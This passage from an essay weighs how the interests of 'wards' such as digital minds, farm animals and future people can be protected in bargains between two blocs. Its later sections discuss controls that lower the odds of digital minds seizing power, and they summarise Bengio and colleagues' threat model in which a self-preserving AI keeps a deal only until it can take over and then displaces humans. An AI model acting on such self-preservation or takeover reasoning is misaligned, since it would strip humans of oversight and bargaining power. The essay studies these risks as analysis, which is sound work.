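An institution is better protected when people have invested in it. People who have spent years learning to work within it lose out if it is abolished. Levinson notes that advocacy groups build up legal expertise and then defend the courts. If C's 15 units included forests, then companies with long leases there and wardens who worked there would resist any seizure. An arrangement can also create its own political supporters. The American tax break on mortgage interest created a large group of homeowners determined to keep it, and a scheme of tradable carbon permits gives businesses a stake in its survival that a carbon tax would not.

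Levinson thinks these effects may be stronger for procedures than for particular policies, because procedures give power to officials and groups who can use it to defend the procedures. If so, a seat in A and B's decisions might last longer than a promised number of units. However, the most durable procedures are those that empower their own beneficiaries. People who gain the vote do not vote to lose it, and digital minds with votes could use them to defend their trustee. Pigs could not do this, and future people will arrive too late to help in the early years, when a new office is most vulnerable. The Israeli and Hungarian offices both lost their powers within about five years, which left little time for anyone to build a career or a business around them.

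Feedback can also work against wards. Levinson cites an account of James Michael Curley, a Boston mayor who used inflammatory rhetoric and redistribution to encourage his opponents to leave the city, shaping an electorate that would keep him in office. A bloc that runs digital minds could do something similar without driving anyone out, by creating millions of minds that were content to see their trustee abolished.

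Hurwicz is more hopeful that the chain of guardians can end, for example in a physical device. Car park spikes slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and some tribes in Washington state used to leave offenders on an island without a boat. A reserve for C on probes that nobody can catch would work like this, and would not depend on anyone's later goodwill. It could suit digital minds able to travel with it, but would be useless to farm animals.

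The chain can also end in people who are too ethical to be corrupted and have enough standing to restrain others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they are rare but do exist. His other remedy is elected office, which requires beneficiaries who can vote. Most wards can't, so they would have to rely on intervenors, and A and B would have to keep choosing such people for posts that cost the blocs money.

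### Wards who will hold power later

A and B might treat some wards well now because those wards could be dangerous later. Suppose A holds 50 units and sees a 30 per cent chance that digital minds will become strong enough to take them all. If A does nothing, it keeps 35 units on average. If it gives the minds 10 units and this reliably wins their goodwill, it keeps 40 whatever happens.

But if A could instead spend 5 units on controls that cut the chance of a takeover to 5 per cent, it would keep 42.75 units on average, and a selfish bloc would choose the controls. Fear of digital minds is as good a reason to keep them weak as to treat them well. That fear protects them only where control is expensive or unreliable, and only if they would remember how A had treated them and act on it.

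Future people will certainly hold power one day, but only people who are young today will hold it while the signatories can still be punished. The reply fails completely for animals.

The goodwill in A's calculation is also doubtful. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people could make a mutually beneficial deal with an AI that wanted to preserve itself but was too weak to disempower them, but that the deal would last only until the AI could take over. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that attacking may lead to its own destruction. That reason for peace disappears if one side finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty. Strong imbalances between human groups, they write, "have generally turned out badly for the underdog".

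If that happened, A's and B's citizens would be in C's position, and a human trustee in talks among AI systems would have only as much influence as the AIs chose to give. Trade would protect humans as long as the AIs needed something from them. Bengio and colleagues note that a predator harms itself if it hunts its prey to extinction, but they think AI is more like an invasive species, because developers design AI systems to do the work that people now do. If AIs displaced people as an invader displaces a native species, people would have nothing to bargain with.

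This forecast could be too pessimistic. Several AIs might restrain one another, and some might care about people, as some people care about pigs. But Bengio and colleagues see no reliable way to produce that concern with present training methods. They propose that, while humans are still the stronger party, people either refrain from building superintelligent agents or first learn to make them safe by design, instead of trying to solve the problem with a better treaty.
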